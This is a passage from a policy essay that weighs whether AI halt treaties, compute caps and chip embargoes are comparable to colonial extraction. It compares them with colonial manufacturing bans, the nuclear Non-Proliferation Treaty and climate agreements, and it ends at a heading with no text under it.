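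The end of a halt could also undo its effect on the ratio. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, an essay on the debate over pausing AI, describes the problem of compute overhang, in which chips keep improving during a pause and developers can take a large step as soon as it ends. If both countries in the worked example stopped training for three years while their hardware kept growing at the old rates, the leader could start a run of 6.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP as soon as the halt ended and the follower one of 8 × 10²⁴, a ratio of 8,000.

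*AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that a pause could make a sudden jump in capability more likely and concentrate immense power in one or a few AI systems. It also predicts that research would go underground or move to countries with looser rules. This second effect would work against freezing existing advantages, because some countries outside the agreement could gain on those inside it.

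The draft treaty is meant to prevent both outcomes. It would cover every country, restrict the design of better chips and allow limits on their production, and it has no end date. The chip restrictions would reduce the overhang by extending the freeze from models to hardware. A short pause that did not cover hardware would restrict followers less while it lasted, but could leave them no closer to the leader when it ended.

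A limit that loosens over time could also preserve existing advantages. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that in November 2026 OpenAI called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Developers would have to prove that their safeguards worked before crossing each new threshold. A company with hundreds of safety researchers could probably do this sooner than a newcomer, and so stay ahead at every step.

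A ceiling above the present frontier would still restrict the leader first. If OpenAI's limit worked like a cap of 10²⁸ FLOP, the leader in the example would reach it after about 20 months. After three years the ratio would be 1,250, compared with 8,000 without the limit. The limit would not affect the follower for many years.

### Shared danger and unequal costs

Advocates of a halt have a more basic reply to the charge that it would freeze existing advantages. They argue that a lead in AI is not worth having. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls AI development "a race to suicide". On this view, if nobody can control superintelligence, the people of the country that builds it will die along with everyone else. A government that understood this would have no reason to catch up, and would help enforce a treaty out of fear for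 its own people.

The treaty's advocates think AI differs from nuclear weapons in this respect. In a talk on the draft treaty, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) said that a nuclear weapon gives its owner a strategic advantage, whereas a misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals conflict with those of humans, would also kill its owner. On this view, a treaty that stopped a country from building one would not deny it anything useful.

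If advocates of a halt are right about the danger, the objection that it would freeze existing advantages is a much weaker reason to reject a halt altogether, because an unequal world is better for nearly everyone than human extinction. This reply may be even more persuasive for countries without frontier developers, which share the danger but can expect less of the profit. *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (Abungu, Malonza and Adan, 2023) describes the concern about AI that pursues goals contrary to human values as well grounded, and examines what part countries in the Global South could play in governing AI.

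Much depends on how likely the catastrophe is. The website concedes that a reckless state might go ahead if it expected a 95 per cent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone, but says the true odds are far worse. Scher and colleagues rely on a weaker claim, that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction is unacceptable. A government that put the chance at one in a thousand might disagree, especially if it believed that advanced AI could end poverty within a generation.

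Nobody knows how much of that benefit would reach poor countries. *The Invisibility Hypothesis* (2026) considers how artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across most intellectual work, would affect the Global South. Widely available expert knowledge and automated research could in principle let poorer countries bypass long-standing obstacles to development, but the paper argues that AGI would not abolish structural inequality. Concentrated compute and proprietary models already favour people in formal economies with plenty of data, and many of the world's poor live outside them. A halt would take little from these people if AGI would have done little for them, but they could lose more than anyone else if it would have brought a doctor's knowledge to villages without doctors.

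The critics' best answer can accept everything the advocates say about the danger. It is a reconstruction, since the decolonial theorists were not replying to this draft. If an unsafe race would kill everyone, that is a reason to stop it, but it does not settle who should bear the burden of stopping, because several different agreements could prevent the same catastrophe.

In the worked example, a common cap of 10²⁵ FLOP bars both countries from training a larger model, whether or not the leader keeps its old one. If the old model is safe, the danger is much the same either way, but the ratio after three years is 125 if the leader keeps the model and 1.25 if it does not. If the old model is dangerous, concern for safety is a reason to withdraw it. The shared danger therefore cannot justify letting the leader keep a closed model for its exclusive use. Advocates would have to defend that by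 the benefits to the model's present users or the need to win the leader's consent.

Instead of withdrawing the model, the leader could keep it running and give other countries access at cost, which would preserve its benefits and spread them more widely. The treaty could also reserve a share of new chips for countries that have few. Sharing the model's weights would further reduce dependence on the leader, but it would make misuse harder to prevent, so the treaty's advocates would have a safety reason to resist it. Paying for access would not create that problem if the leader kept its safeguards in place.

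Leaders may refuse to sign on those terms. Scher and colleagues admit that their draft already "cedes the U.S. technological lead", because American companies could no longer extend it. Asking those companies to give up or share their best models would make agreement even harder. A poorer country that believed in the danger might then accept an unfair halt rather than no halt.

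## Where the comparison with colonial extraction fails and where it holds

Anyone who thinks that the AI industry takes data, labour and minerals from poorer countries has a reason to want it to grow more slowly. The complaint about extraction therefore does not directly support the claim that limits on AI are colonial, and may even support the limits. A critic who makes that claim needs a further premise. One possible premise is that empires also withheld technology, so a limit can be colonial without taking anything. Another is that colonial power is a hierarchy between peoples, which a rule can strengthen even if nobody loses property.

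In 2017 Antonio Casilli, who studies digital labour, warned against the "neocolonialism pitfall", the assumption that every power relation between countries is neocolonial (recounted in Couldry and Mejias, 2022, *The decolonial turn in data and technology research*). Casilli thought this also reduced formerly colonised countries to victims who could not act for themselves. An American ban on selling chips to China is a power relation between countries, but a critic who calls it colonial has to show what makes it so.

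### Method or function

Thatcher and colleagues proposed the term "data colonialism" in 2016 as a metaphor. Couldry and Mejias use it literally, and much of the criticism concerns that choice.

Segura and Waisbord (2019) argue in *Between Data Capitalism and Data Citizenship* that colonialism is "unthinkable without violence". They write that technology companies use underhand techniques to extract value from people but are not backed by standing armies or slavery. They also reject the comparison between a company's terms of service and the *Requerimiento*, the Spanish demand for submission. In their view, religious conversion was part of a conquest that enslaved people, while terms of service follow ordinary legal practice. They prefer to call what the companies do data extractivism or data exploitation.

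Couldry and Mejias reply that the parallel is in function, which they described in an LSE Review of Books interview about *Data Grab* as "to extract, to dispossess". They said that colonialism's contexts, intensity and methods had always varied. They add that historical colonialism came to rely less on physical violence and more on law and supposedly scientific data collection.

Colonial governments ruled through law and paperwork as well as soldiers. But a definition of colonialism that leaves out conquest also covers much that nobody calls colonial, such as a domestic monopoly that takes its customers' data and persuades them that this is normal. Segura and Waisbord's terms describe the same conduct without that problem. The word "colonialism" adds a historical claim that taking resources from colonies made industrial capitalism possible and that taking data is preparing capitalism's next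 stage.

If colonialism is defined by its function, as dispossessing people of a resource and making the loss seem normal, the word is harder to apply to limits on AI. A compute cap on training runs takes nobody's land, data or labour. If critics counted future opportunities as a resource, every patent and fishing quota would dispossess somebody too.

Calzati (2020), in *Decolonising “Data Colonialism”*, objects that data-colonialism theory treats colonialism as having a fixed essence and neglects its material history. Calzati uses China to argue that datafication, the conversion of social life into data, grows out of a more complex network than the theory allows. Couldry and Mejias do count China, alongside the West, as a centre of data extraction. Their account has the odd implication that an American chip embargo on China would be one coloniser restricting another, and that most people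 in both countries would be among the colonised.

Segura and Waisbord also point out that data collection leaves many people out. In 2015 only 54.4 per cent of Latin Americans used the internet, and access was growing mainly among the better off. If companies had wanted everyone's data, Segura and Waisbord argue, they would have connected the rest. Couldry and Mejias answer that American technology companies are now building connections in many countries, which will allow wide data collection. Both arguments could be true at different times. But people without a connection are harmed by exclusion, and losing access to advanced AI under a cap or an embargo would be the same kind of harm.

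Halpern, in *Uneven development*, accepts that colonial history still shapes data infrastructure but warns against broad analogies between past empires and today's platforms. Halpern wants scholars to study specific colonial systems and their archives. Colonial restrictions on manufacturing can be compared in this specific way, and they are more relevant to compute limits than the seizure of land is.

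### Empires that withheld technology

Britain's Iron Act of 1750 was meant to keep its American colonies supplying raw material. According to King, in *The British Iron Act 1750*, Parliament removed duties on colonial pig iron and, at first only in London, on bar iron. It also forbade the colonists to build three kinds of works that prepared iron for craftsmen:

- slitting and rolling mills, which cut flat bars into rods for nails or rolled them into sheets;
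- plating forges with tilt hammers, which struck fast enough to thin iron for blades and scythes;
- steel furnaces, which supplied the hard cutting edge for tools.

Anyone who built one of the banned works risked a £200 penalty, and a governor who failed to suppress it risked £500. King thinks the ban may have come from a petition by the ironmongers and smiths of Birmingham, who made the finished goods. The Maryland State Archives hold instructions for the colony's governor, Samuel Ogle, to take "Especial Care" that nobody built or continued such works after the deadline.

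The Act had something like grandfathering. Governors had to certify existing works, and their returns listed four slitting or rolling mills, 13 plating forges and four steel furnaces. The text banned continuing such works, but King suggests the certificates may have been a way to protect existing owners. Owners in New Jersey apparently carried on undisturbed.

Portugal tried something similar in Brazil. By the 1770s colonial officials were complaining that local cloth might make the colony independent of Portuguese manufactures (Libby 1997, *Reconsidering Textile Production in Late Colonial Brazil*). In 1785 the crown prohibited Brazilians from making any cotton cloth except the coarsest plain kind.

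A 1934 case shows the same conflict of interest in a milder form. British rope and twine manufacturers told the government that binder twine from the Tanganyika Cordage Company, in what is now Tanzania, was threatening their home market. Hansard (1934) records a question in Parliament about the prohibitive tariffs with which the company had been threatened. The minister replied that the threat had not taken effect. The day before, he had reported an agreement that he called completely satisfactory to the Tanganyikan business.

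Colonial powers did withhold industry from their colonies, so a defender of compute limits cannot dismiss the comparison just because a cap takes nothing. But the laws that did this left manufacturers in Birmingham and Portugal free to expand, whereas a compute cap that applies in both California and Kenya restricts both.

Restrictions on chipmaking equipment are much closer to the Iron Act. Under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, member countries could normally buy chips but not the machines for making them. American colonists could likewise buy British nails, but the Act barred them from building mills to make the rods for their own nails.

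The treaty's drafters want few factories so that inspectors can watch them all, whereas Birmingham's ironmongers wanted customers. Inspectors could also watch a jointly owned factory in Brazil or India, and treaty members could share the profits of existing factories. If the countries with factories refused such arrangements even where the arrangements were equally safe, they would be protecting their industry, and the comparison with 1750 would hold.

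### What the bans achieved

King found no evidence that anyone closed a mill under the Iron Act. Samuel Ogden built a new slitting mill in New Jersey in defiance of it. When Governor Franklin came to investigate, Ogden entertained him so well that he left satisfied the rumour was groundless. Exports of American pig iron to England and Wales rose from about 2,250 tons a year before the Act to an average of 2,900 tons a year up to 1768, so Britain did get more of the raw material Parliament wanted.

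Portugal's ban on weaving in Brazil had little or no effect, according to Libby, mainly because it exempted the coarse cloth for slaves' clothing and sacks that most weavers made. Officials seized no more than 13 looms, while a 1786 survey of roughly half the captaincy of Minas Gerais listed 1,248. Women worked almost all of these looms, and most produced cloth for the household. Local weaving suffered more after 1808, when Brazil opened its ports to foreign trade and cheap British factory cloth undermined it wherever transport costs were low.

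These results are weak evidence about chip controls, because looms are easy to build and hide, while the most advanced chips come from a handful of factories. The Brazilian example still complicates the criticism of compute limits, because weavers there survived a colonial prohibition and then lost their markets to open trade. A Kenyan company building a language model could similarly lose its customers to a cheaper American service without any cap or embargo. Rejecting limits on AI would not by itself protect local industry, and Kwet's complaint about dependency would apply to open trade as much as to compute limits.

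### A law that also binds its authors

A common cap would restrict the richest developers first, as in the earlier example of a leader and a follower. None of the colonial manufacturing bans described here worked that way, so the comparison is weakest for a cap with no exemptions.

The comparison could hold even for a rule that applies to everyone, as a hypothetical version of the Iron Act shows. If Parliament had banned new steel furnaces throughout the empire, including England, English steelmakers would have opposed the ban because it stopped them expanding. But they would have kept their existing furnaces around Sheffield, Stourbridge and elsewhere, while the colonies would have kept four, one of them idle. The ban would have treated everyone alike on paper and still preserved England's lead in steel.

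Exempting existing AI models has a similar effect. A cap without that exemption would be fairer than the imaginary law because it would limit what countries already have as well as what they build next.

### Land, ore and data

As Mejias and Couldry concede, copying data leaves the original in place, unlike seizing land or digging up ore. This weakens the comparison with land seizure.

But a company can hold the only copy of what it has recorded. Couldry and Mejias told the LSE Review of Books that much data is worth more to a corporation when it keeps the data for its own use than when it sells it. A delivery company, for instance, may know more about traffic in Nairobi than the city government does. The city could pay to collect the same kind of information, but it could not recover the records of past years. People can also lose income to a system trained on their work, even though they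 keep the originals.

The difference between land and data matters for limits on AI, partly because it favours countries that are behind. A developer in Nairobi can train a model on public Swahili text that an American company has already used, since the company's earlier use doesn't exhaust it. The developer is more likely to lack chips and money than access to the text.

The comparison partly holds for value already taken. A treaty that ended colonial conquest in 1800 but let every empire keep the land it had taken would have prevented further harm without repairing past harm. A halt on AI development that let companies keep their closed models would do much the same for data, because the companies could keep selling what they had made from it. However, returning land usually means someone has to leave, while many people can use a model at once, so its owners have less excuse for offering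 nothing.

### What a halt would do to demand

Couldry and Mejias's political programme has more in common with a slowdown than with a race to catch up. They helped to create a Non-Aligned Technologies Movement, named after the Cold War grouping of states outside the American and Soviet blocs. The principles they list for it include boycotting extractive technologies, and taxing and sanctioning large technology companies to repair the damage those companies have done. In the LSE interview they attacked the premise that AI will become smarter and solve more problems if people hand over more data. Someone who accepts these positions would have little reason to defend larger training runs, though the positions do not amount to endorsing a halt treaty.

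How much a halt would reduce extraction depends on the resource. Data centres use electricity, and many evaporate water to cool their machines, whatever the machines are computing. Suppose a fifth of one data centre's work is training frontier models. If the training stops and the chips stand idle, the centre's water use falls by roughly a fifth. If the owner instead rents out the chips to run existing models, which the draft treaty allows, water use does not fall, and nearby residents might notice no difference.

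A limit on chip production would reduce demand for the metals used in chips and servers, although the treaty would still allow owners to replace worn-out chips. The limit would do much less for cobalt miners in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, because most cobalt goes into batteries for cars, phones and other devices.

A limit on chips would prevent future growth more than it would reduce present use. If the world's AI data centres would otherwise double in size every two years, holding them at today's level for six years would leave them at an eighth of the size they would have reached. Communities near planned sites could avoid losing water or farmland, but those beside existing data centres would gain much less.

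Limits on training would not end the demand for data. By the usual rule of thumb, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP can train a model with ten billion weights on about 17 trillion tokens. A developer would probably have to collect a large part of the public internet to assemble that much text. Most of the companies that Couldry and Mejias criticise, including data brokers and delivery apps, use personal data for purposes unrelated to frontier models, so they could keep collecting it during a complete halt to training.

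A compute cap could even increase the demand for labelling. Developers who cannot improve a model with more compute have a stronger reason to buy better data, including answers that people have written or checked. A full halt would be more likely to reduce this work, though companies would still need people to check existing models. Couldry and Mejias mention in their interview that low-paid workers in the Philippines remove violent videos from YouTube, and a halt would not affect those workers.

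Any reduction in data labelling would also mean that workers lose wages. Critics of extraction call either for fair pay and public control or for an end to the extraction, and these demands conflict when people depend on the extractive work for their income. A government that supported a halt to end exploitation would need a plan for the workers who lost their contracts.

The reply that extraction would continue under a halt is therefore largely correct for data and existing data centres, but less so for new construction. This means a halt would not remedy data colonialism, but it does not make the halt itself colonial, because the same extraction would continue without it.

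### Force and consent

The contrast with colonial violence works better for data collection than for a halt treaty. A person can refuse an app without facing soldiers, even if refusing puts them at a disadvantage. But a halt treaty has to restrain countries that do not want to stop. The draft treaty would use sanctions against countries that did not join, and if those failed, its members would have to choose between backing down and using stronger coercion.

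Colonial armies seized land and labour for powers that lived under different rules. Members of a halt treaty would enforce a restriction they had accepted themselves, on an activity they believed could kill everyone. This difference is substantial, but it narrows if members keep large closed models and punish another country for training a similar one, and it narrows further if that country had no part in writing the treaty.

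Export controls are less violent than conquest because a government can enforce them by punishing sellers within its reach. But they are also less reciprocal than a common treaty. The target does not have to consent, and the country imposing them does not have to accept the same restriction.

### Hierarchy without taking

Critics can still apply Quijano's idea of coloniality despite most of these differences, because a rule can strengthen a hierarchy left over from colonial times even if it takes no resources and nobody uses force.

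This version of the comparison is the most flexible and is easy to overuse, because colonialism helped to shape the world that nearly every international rule comes from. To say something specific about an AI limit, a critic would have to show how a colonial hierarchy influenced its terms, and that the limit leaves the disadvantaged side with less power than it would otherwise have had. The first is difficult to show for the Diffusion Rule, because its list of American partners followed present alliances more closely than former empires. The second is easier, because the rule would have made most countries depend on decisions in Washington.

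A related criticism from decolonial thought is that the theory of data colonialism concentrates on the taking of resources, while Quijano was at least as concerned with Europe's belief that its own way of knowing was universal. A reader who learns only about extraction might conclude that stronger privacy law is the answer and never ask who defined the problem.

Mohamed and colleagues object that the Asilomar principles of 2017, an early set of guidelines for AI, did not recognise that conflict zones in developing countries feel risks to peace and security first. The principles covered autonomous weapons and the safety of artificial general intelligence, which Mohamed and colleagues also consider critical. The same complaint could apply to a halt treaty that dealt with superintelligence but ignored the surveillance tools already in use in poorer countries. It would be a good reason to widen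 the agenda, but it would not show that the danger from superintelligence was imaginary or that people in those countries would escape it.

*Decolonial AI* summarises dependency theory, a body of mainly Latin American work on why some countries stay poor, as tying colonial history to present underdevelopment and economic imbalance. *Critical data studies with Latin America* (2024) notes that dependency theorists criticise the idea that countries develop by passing through the same stages. Someone who agrees with them might reject the assumption behind the freeze charge that some countries lead and others follow on the same path. On this view, a country could become more dependent by training ever larger models on foreign chips, or less dependent by using small models on machines it controlled. Such a critic would care less about a compute cap than about who owned the chips used under it.

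### Testing three measures

The four complaints apply differently to a chip embargo, a common cap and a full halt. In the table, the embargo is one government's ban on selling AI chips to named countries. The cap is a worldwide ceiling on training runs that also covers existing models. The halt follows the draft treaty, which limits research and chipmaking and exempts old models.

| Complaint | Chip embargo | Common cap | Full halt |
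|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Does not fit | Does not fit, though demand for data could rise | Does not fit, though owners keep the gains from past extraction |
| Dependency | Fits | Fits weakly, and mostly near the ceiling | Fits |
| Exclusion from rule-making | Fits | Depends on who sets and changes the ceiling | Depends on who drafts and runs the treaty |
| One way of knowing | Fits weakly | Fits weakly | Fits in part |

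The embargo most resembles colonial policy in how it is made, since one government writes it and the countries under it have no vote. The abandoned Diffusion Rule would have looked especially unfair to Congo, which supplies most of the world's cobalt but did not qualify even for the small-order exception. But the rule did not cause the mining, and withdrawing it did not improve the miners' pay, so complaints about the mineral trade and about access to chips need separate remedies. The embargo also differs from the Iron Act because it stops the sale of finished goods, whereas Britain wanted to sell them to its colonies.

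A common cap is the hardest of the three to describe as colonial. It takes nothing from poorer countries, applies to the leaders first and leaves everyone free to buy chips for other purposes. A country could still object that it had no say in where the cap was set, or that the cap did not reduce its dependence on foreign suppliers. That second objection would be much stronger if the cap exempted old models.

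The comparison with colonial extraction has its most mixed result for a full halt. A halt could slow the growth in demand for land, water and metals, as many critics of extraction want. But it would also keep chipmaking in a few countries and restrict research that might let others manage with less hardware, so the complaint about dependency applies more to a halt than to a simple cap. Many countries might accept that dependence for a time if they believed the alternative was extinction, but the treaty would then need to guarantee their supply of chips and services.

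The complaint about ways of knowing applies to the halt mainly through the exceptions the halt might allow, such as those for medical technology and self-driving vehicles. A government whose people depend on small farms might care more about detecting crop disease, or about speech systems for languages that few people write. Whether it got an exception would depend on which uses of AI the authority's members considered valuable.

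## Nuclear and climate agreements as comparisons

For critics of unequal limits on AI, the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is a closer precedent than the colonial seizure of resources. It allows five countries to keep nuclear weapons and requires every other member to do without them. A country can object to that division even if it has lost no land, labour or data. Climate treaties are a different precedent because they place more responsibility on rich countries than on poor ones.

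### The nuclear bargain

The 1968 NPT defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 (UNODA, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*). The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had done so. Any other country that joins must promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect its nuclear materials.

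These countries get two promises in return. Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" of all members to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and commits those with the technology to help share it, especially with developing countries. Article VI commits every member to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament, but sets no deadline.

Tannenwald argues in *Justice and Fairness in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* that countries can accept unequal rules if the inequality has a principled basis. In the NPT, that basis is the exchange of non-proliferation for disarmament, which made the division between countries with and without nuclear weapons look temporary. Many countries without the weapons now suspect that it is permanent. The IAEA checks that they do not acquire nuclear weapons, but no institution checks that the nuclear-armed countries disarm.

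Members of the NPT extended it indefinitely in 1995. Hanson (2026) writes that the nuclear powers are modernising and in some cases expanding their arsenals, and that New START, which limited American and Russian strategic weapons, has lapsed without a successor. In May 2026 the NPT review conference ended without an agreed statement for the third time in a row, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). The main obstacle was a dispute about Iran, so the failure is better evidence about the general state of the treaty than about Article VI.

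### India's objection

India first tested a nuclear device in 1974, seven years after the NPT's cutoff for recognition as a nuclear-weapon state, and it never signed the treaty. In May 1998 it carried out five more tests. Singh, an adviser to the Indian prime minister, defended them in *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (1998).

Singh asked why deterrence should work in the West but not in India. He argued that nuclear weapons would make India safer if they made the five recognised powers safer, and that weapons too dangerous for India were too dangerous for any country. India would therefore accept either disarmament by all countries or equal security for all. Singh thought the 1995 extension had ruled out disarmament by permanently legitimising the existing arsenals.

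The complaint also covered countries that had no nuclear weapons but were protected by an ally's. Japan, South Korea and the members of NATO had American protection, and Singh wrote that only Africa and southern Asia had no such arrangement. He called these differing standards of security "a sort of international nuclear apartheid".

Singh objects to a rule that gives some countries a permanent status and denies it to others. This objection does not depend on anyone having taken anything from India. Critics of AI limits mostly object to the same kind of rule.

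An awkward consequence of the argument is that India's rivals would also have a right to equal security. Pakistan tested its own nuclear weapons two weeks after India. An article in the magazine Himal Southasian rejected the anti-imperialist case for the bomb altogether. It argued that India had been militarily more secure before the tests than a decade earlier, and that New Delhi had long called nuclear deterrence abhorrent.

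### What countries without the bomb gained

The usual reply to Singh is that the treaty benefits countries without nuclear weapons even if the five never disarm. A government that gives up the bomb gets some assurance that its neighbours have done the same. The American political scientist Joseph Nye made a version of this argument after Russia invaded Ukraine, which had given up the Soviet warheads on its territory. He argued that all countries would gain more in the long term from a strong non-proliferation regime than from their own arsenals (Nye 2022).

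An essay archived by the Federation of American Scientists bases the case for nonproliferation on an Irish resolution at the UN in 1958. More nuclear powers would mean more chances of an accidental war, or of a catalytic one, in which a smaller country's actions draw in the superpowers. According to the essay, everyone gains from avoiding such wars, so it is unnecessary to offer countries disarmament or technology in return for their restraint.

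President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them now. The treaty probably helped keep the number down, although alliances and cost also discouraged countries from building them.

The gains have been uneven. Russia broke the assurances it gave in 1994 about Ukraine's borders. Iran was a member of the NPT when the United States and Israel attacked nuclear facilities that were under IAEA safeguards. Although the IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, the attack showed other members that joining does not protect them from nuclear-armed states.

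How much of this reply applies to AI depends on a country's main concern. If it mainly fears that somebody will build an AI system that nobody can control, it gains from a limit on everyone else, just as Kenya is safer because Tanzania has no nuclear weapons. The comparison is weaker if its main concern is income, since Tanzania's lack of a large language model does little to make Kenya better off.

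### Chips in place of uranium

Several proposals for governing AI borrow from the nuclear treaties. The most direct is Belfield's (2025) *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, which proposes an International AI Agency to set safety standards for frontier AI, check compliance and help spread the benefits. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to countries that had not met the agency's standards. Article III of the NPT similarly forbids members to supply nuclear material to non-weapon states without safeguards.

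Belfield expects the threat of refusal to work because AI chips go out of date within a few years, so a country cannot rely on a stockpile. Chip supply is also easier to control than nuclear supply, because many steps in making AI chips have only one to three manufacturers, while each of the goods that nuclear exporters watch has between 6 and 59.

Belfield acknowledges that critics may say the agreement, like the NPT, creates an unfair divide. Its formal terms are more open than the NPT's. The NPT's 1967 cutoff bars India from recognition as a nuclear-weapon state however it behaves, but any country that adopted the agency's standards could buy chips, whatever it had built before. The standards would also apply to the leading countries' own companies. China would have a way to resume buying advanced chips, which Belfield contrasts with the export controls in force in 2024.

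Belfield also proposes a partnership led by the United States in which allied governments and companies would carry out frontier training together. If this became the only project permitted to train at the frontier, its members would be a closed group like the five nuclear-weapon states. Other countries might receive its products but could not build their own equivalent. Belfield's chip agreement also has no counterpart to Article VI of the NPT, so it would not commit the leaders to giving up their position one day. The five weapon states did make that commitment, and other NPT members can complain that they have not kept it.

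Another weakness of the comparison between chips and uranium is that the same AI chips can train a small model for diagnosing crop disease or contribute to a prohibited training run. Power reactors typically run on uranium enriched to about 5 per cent, while a bomb usually needs about 90 per cent. Inspectors can therefore tell reactor fuel from weapons material, and a country can have electricity without the means to make a bomb. O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, points out that AI chips have a much wider range of harmless uses than highly enriched uranium. Denying a country chips therefore does it more harm than denying it weapons material, so a right to peaceful use would have to be more generous.

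### Owning or renting the technology

O'Keefe's title refers to Atoms for Peace, the policy that President Eisenhower announced at the UN on 8 December 1953. The United States offered other countries civilian nuclear technology on condition that they used it peacefully. The policy led to the founding of the IAEA in 1957 and, later, to the exchange at the centre of the NPT.

Under O'Keefe's Chips for Peace proposal, members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits, and keep non-members from developing dangerous systems, partly by refusing them chips. The countries that gained most from AI would have to contribute most to sharing, and O'Keefe wants the recipients to take the lead in saying what they need. The help could be cheap access to models, computing power for running them, training for local staff, or cash. He accepts that many people in the Global South feel earlier programmes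 of this kind fell short.

Ahmad (2026), a Pakistani writer, draws the opposite lesson from the same history in *From Atoms for Peace to AI for Allies*, published in Pakistan's Express Tribune in July. Ahmad argues that Eisenhower's offer let Washington decide who could have nuclear knowledge and when to cut them off. For Pakistan, the most direct example is the series of American sanctions over its own nuclear programme. Expertise, Ahmad writes, "was leased, with the lessor retaining the right of eviction". Ahmad presents American offers of AI chips and models to friendly countries as a new lease on similar terms.

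American intentions partly support this account. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Joseph Nye, 1987* (1987), Nye said the United States had hoped its nuclear exports would give it leverage over recipient countries. It used that leverage after India's 1974 test by stopping fuel supplies to the reactors at Tarapur, and France eventually took over the supply. But the sanctions on Pakistan were a response to a weapons programme, so they do not show that Washington would cut off a country that kept to the terms.

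The AI case is worse than the nuclear one in one way. India still had the Tarapur reactors when the fuel supply stopped, and had time to find another supplier. A hospital that uses a model on an American company's servers can lose it within hours. Ahmad cites the June 2026 order that took two of Anthropic's models offline and concludes that universities and hospitals abroad have a licence that the US government can withdraw. Unlike the sanctions on Pakistan, that order was not a response to anything those users had done.

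O'Keefe and Ahmad disagree about whether a supplier should be able to take the technology back. O'Keefe warns that a country could accept chips or model weights, leave the agreement and keep them, so he wants forms of help that remain safe if a recipient defects. Renting out access meets that condition because the supplier can end it, but Ahmad objects to the supplier having that power. Cash and training are easier to agree on because the supplier cannot take back an engineer's education, and paying for it does not give anyone a dangerous model.

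Article V of the NPT could help with the price of renting AI models. In the 1960s some engineers hoped to use nuclear explosions to dig canals and harbours, and Article V promised non-weapon states the benefits of such explosions at a charge that would exclude research and development costs. An AI treaty could apply the same rule to closed models, so that other countries paid for the electricity and hardware their requests used but not for the original training. Governments never concluded the special agreement that Article V called for, which suggests that the paying countries should insist on settling the details before they sign an AI treaty.

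### A ban with no weapon states

A halt treaty that barred everyone from exceeding its ceiling and required everyone to withdraw models above it would have no counterpart to the five nuclear-weapon states. It would be closer to the treaties on chemical and biological weapons, which, as Tannenwald notes, apply the same bans and inspections to every member. The Chemical Weapons Convention also required members to destroy their existing stocks, which the United States finished doing in 2023.

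India refused to join the NPT but was an original party to both of these treaties. Singh cited this as evidence that India would accept restrictions if they applied to everyone. The comparison is imperfect because nuclear weapons mattered more to India's security than the weapons these treaties cover. Still, India's record suggests that it objected to the NPT's division between countries more than to arms control itself.

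The draft halt treaty falls between the two types. It lets owners keep older models above its ceiling, so its starting date would separate the leaders from everyone else, roughly as the NPT's cutoff date of 1 January 1967 does. The leaders would still have a weaker position than the five nuclear-weapon states, because the draft would stop companies from training larger successors to the models they kept, while the NPT does not limit the size or quality of the five arsenals.

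The nuclear comparison fits the draft's rules on chipmaking better. The NPT allows a country to enrich uranium for fuel, but enrichment plants can also produce material for weapons. Governments worried about proliferation have therefore pressed other countries to buy fuel instead of making it, and the United Arab Emirates agreed to do so permanently in a deal with the United States. At least eighteen countries, mostly rich and powerful, already enriched uranium when Tannenwald wrote. The new norm of buying fuel looked to countries without enrichment plants like the haves "pulling up the drawbridge behind them".

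South Korea, an American ally, was among the strongest opponents because the United States let Japan enrich uranium but asked South Korea not to. A treaty that let every member buy chips but kept the factories in a few countries would invite the same complaint from former colonies and other countries alike.

### Common but differentiated responsibilities

Climate law places different demands on different countries because they are unequal. Under the 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, countries act according to their "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities". This means that every country has a duty to protect the climate, but rich countries should lead because they have caused more of the problem and have more resources to solve it.

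The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 applied this principle by setting binding targets for a list of industrialised countries. Together, the targets would have cut those countries' emissions to about 5 per cent below the 1990 level. Developing countries, including China and India, had no binding targets. The US Senate had already voted 95 to 0 against any agreement of that kind, and the United States never ratified the protocol. Within a decade China had become the world's largest emitter. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, every country sets its own target, and rich countries still have a duty to provide finance.

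The argument from ability to pay is easy to apply to AI. The United States and its largest companies can afford inspectors, safety research and compensation far more easily than Kenya. Belfield mentions a similar French proposal, a "1% AI" solidarity mechanism to fund computing infrastructure in developing countries.

Historical responsibility transfers less well from climate agreements to AI. Carbon dioxide from a British factory in 1900 is still warming the planet, whereas a training run that ended in 2024 does no comparable damage by itself. The leading AI companies have still contributed to the danger by developing the methods and starting the race that make a limit necessary. That could justify asking them to pay more, although some of the methods came from published research by people in many countries.

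An AI treaty that followed Kyoto in exempting every country that climate law classes as developing would exempt China, which has frontier developers, and the United Arab Emirates, which exports compute. The 1987 Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer has a better test. It gave a developing country ten extra years to comply if the country used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main chemicals per person. From 1990, a fund paid much of the cost of switching to substitutes. Rich countries had largely stopped using chlorofluorocarbons by 1996, and developing countries by 2010.

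A test based on compute per person would still favour China, because Epoch AI estimates that China's share of the computing power of leading AI chips is well below its share of the world's population. An AI treaty would therefore also have to consider the size of each country's largest training runs. The tests should be easy to update, since a country's position can change much faster in AI than in heavy industry.

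### Kicking away the ladder

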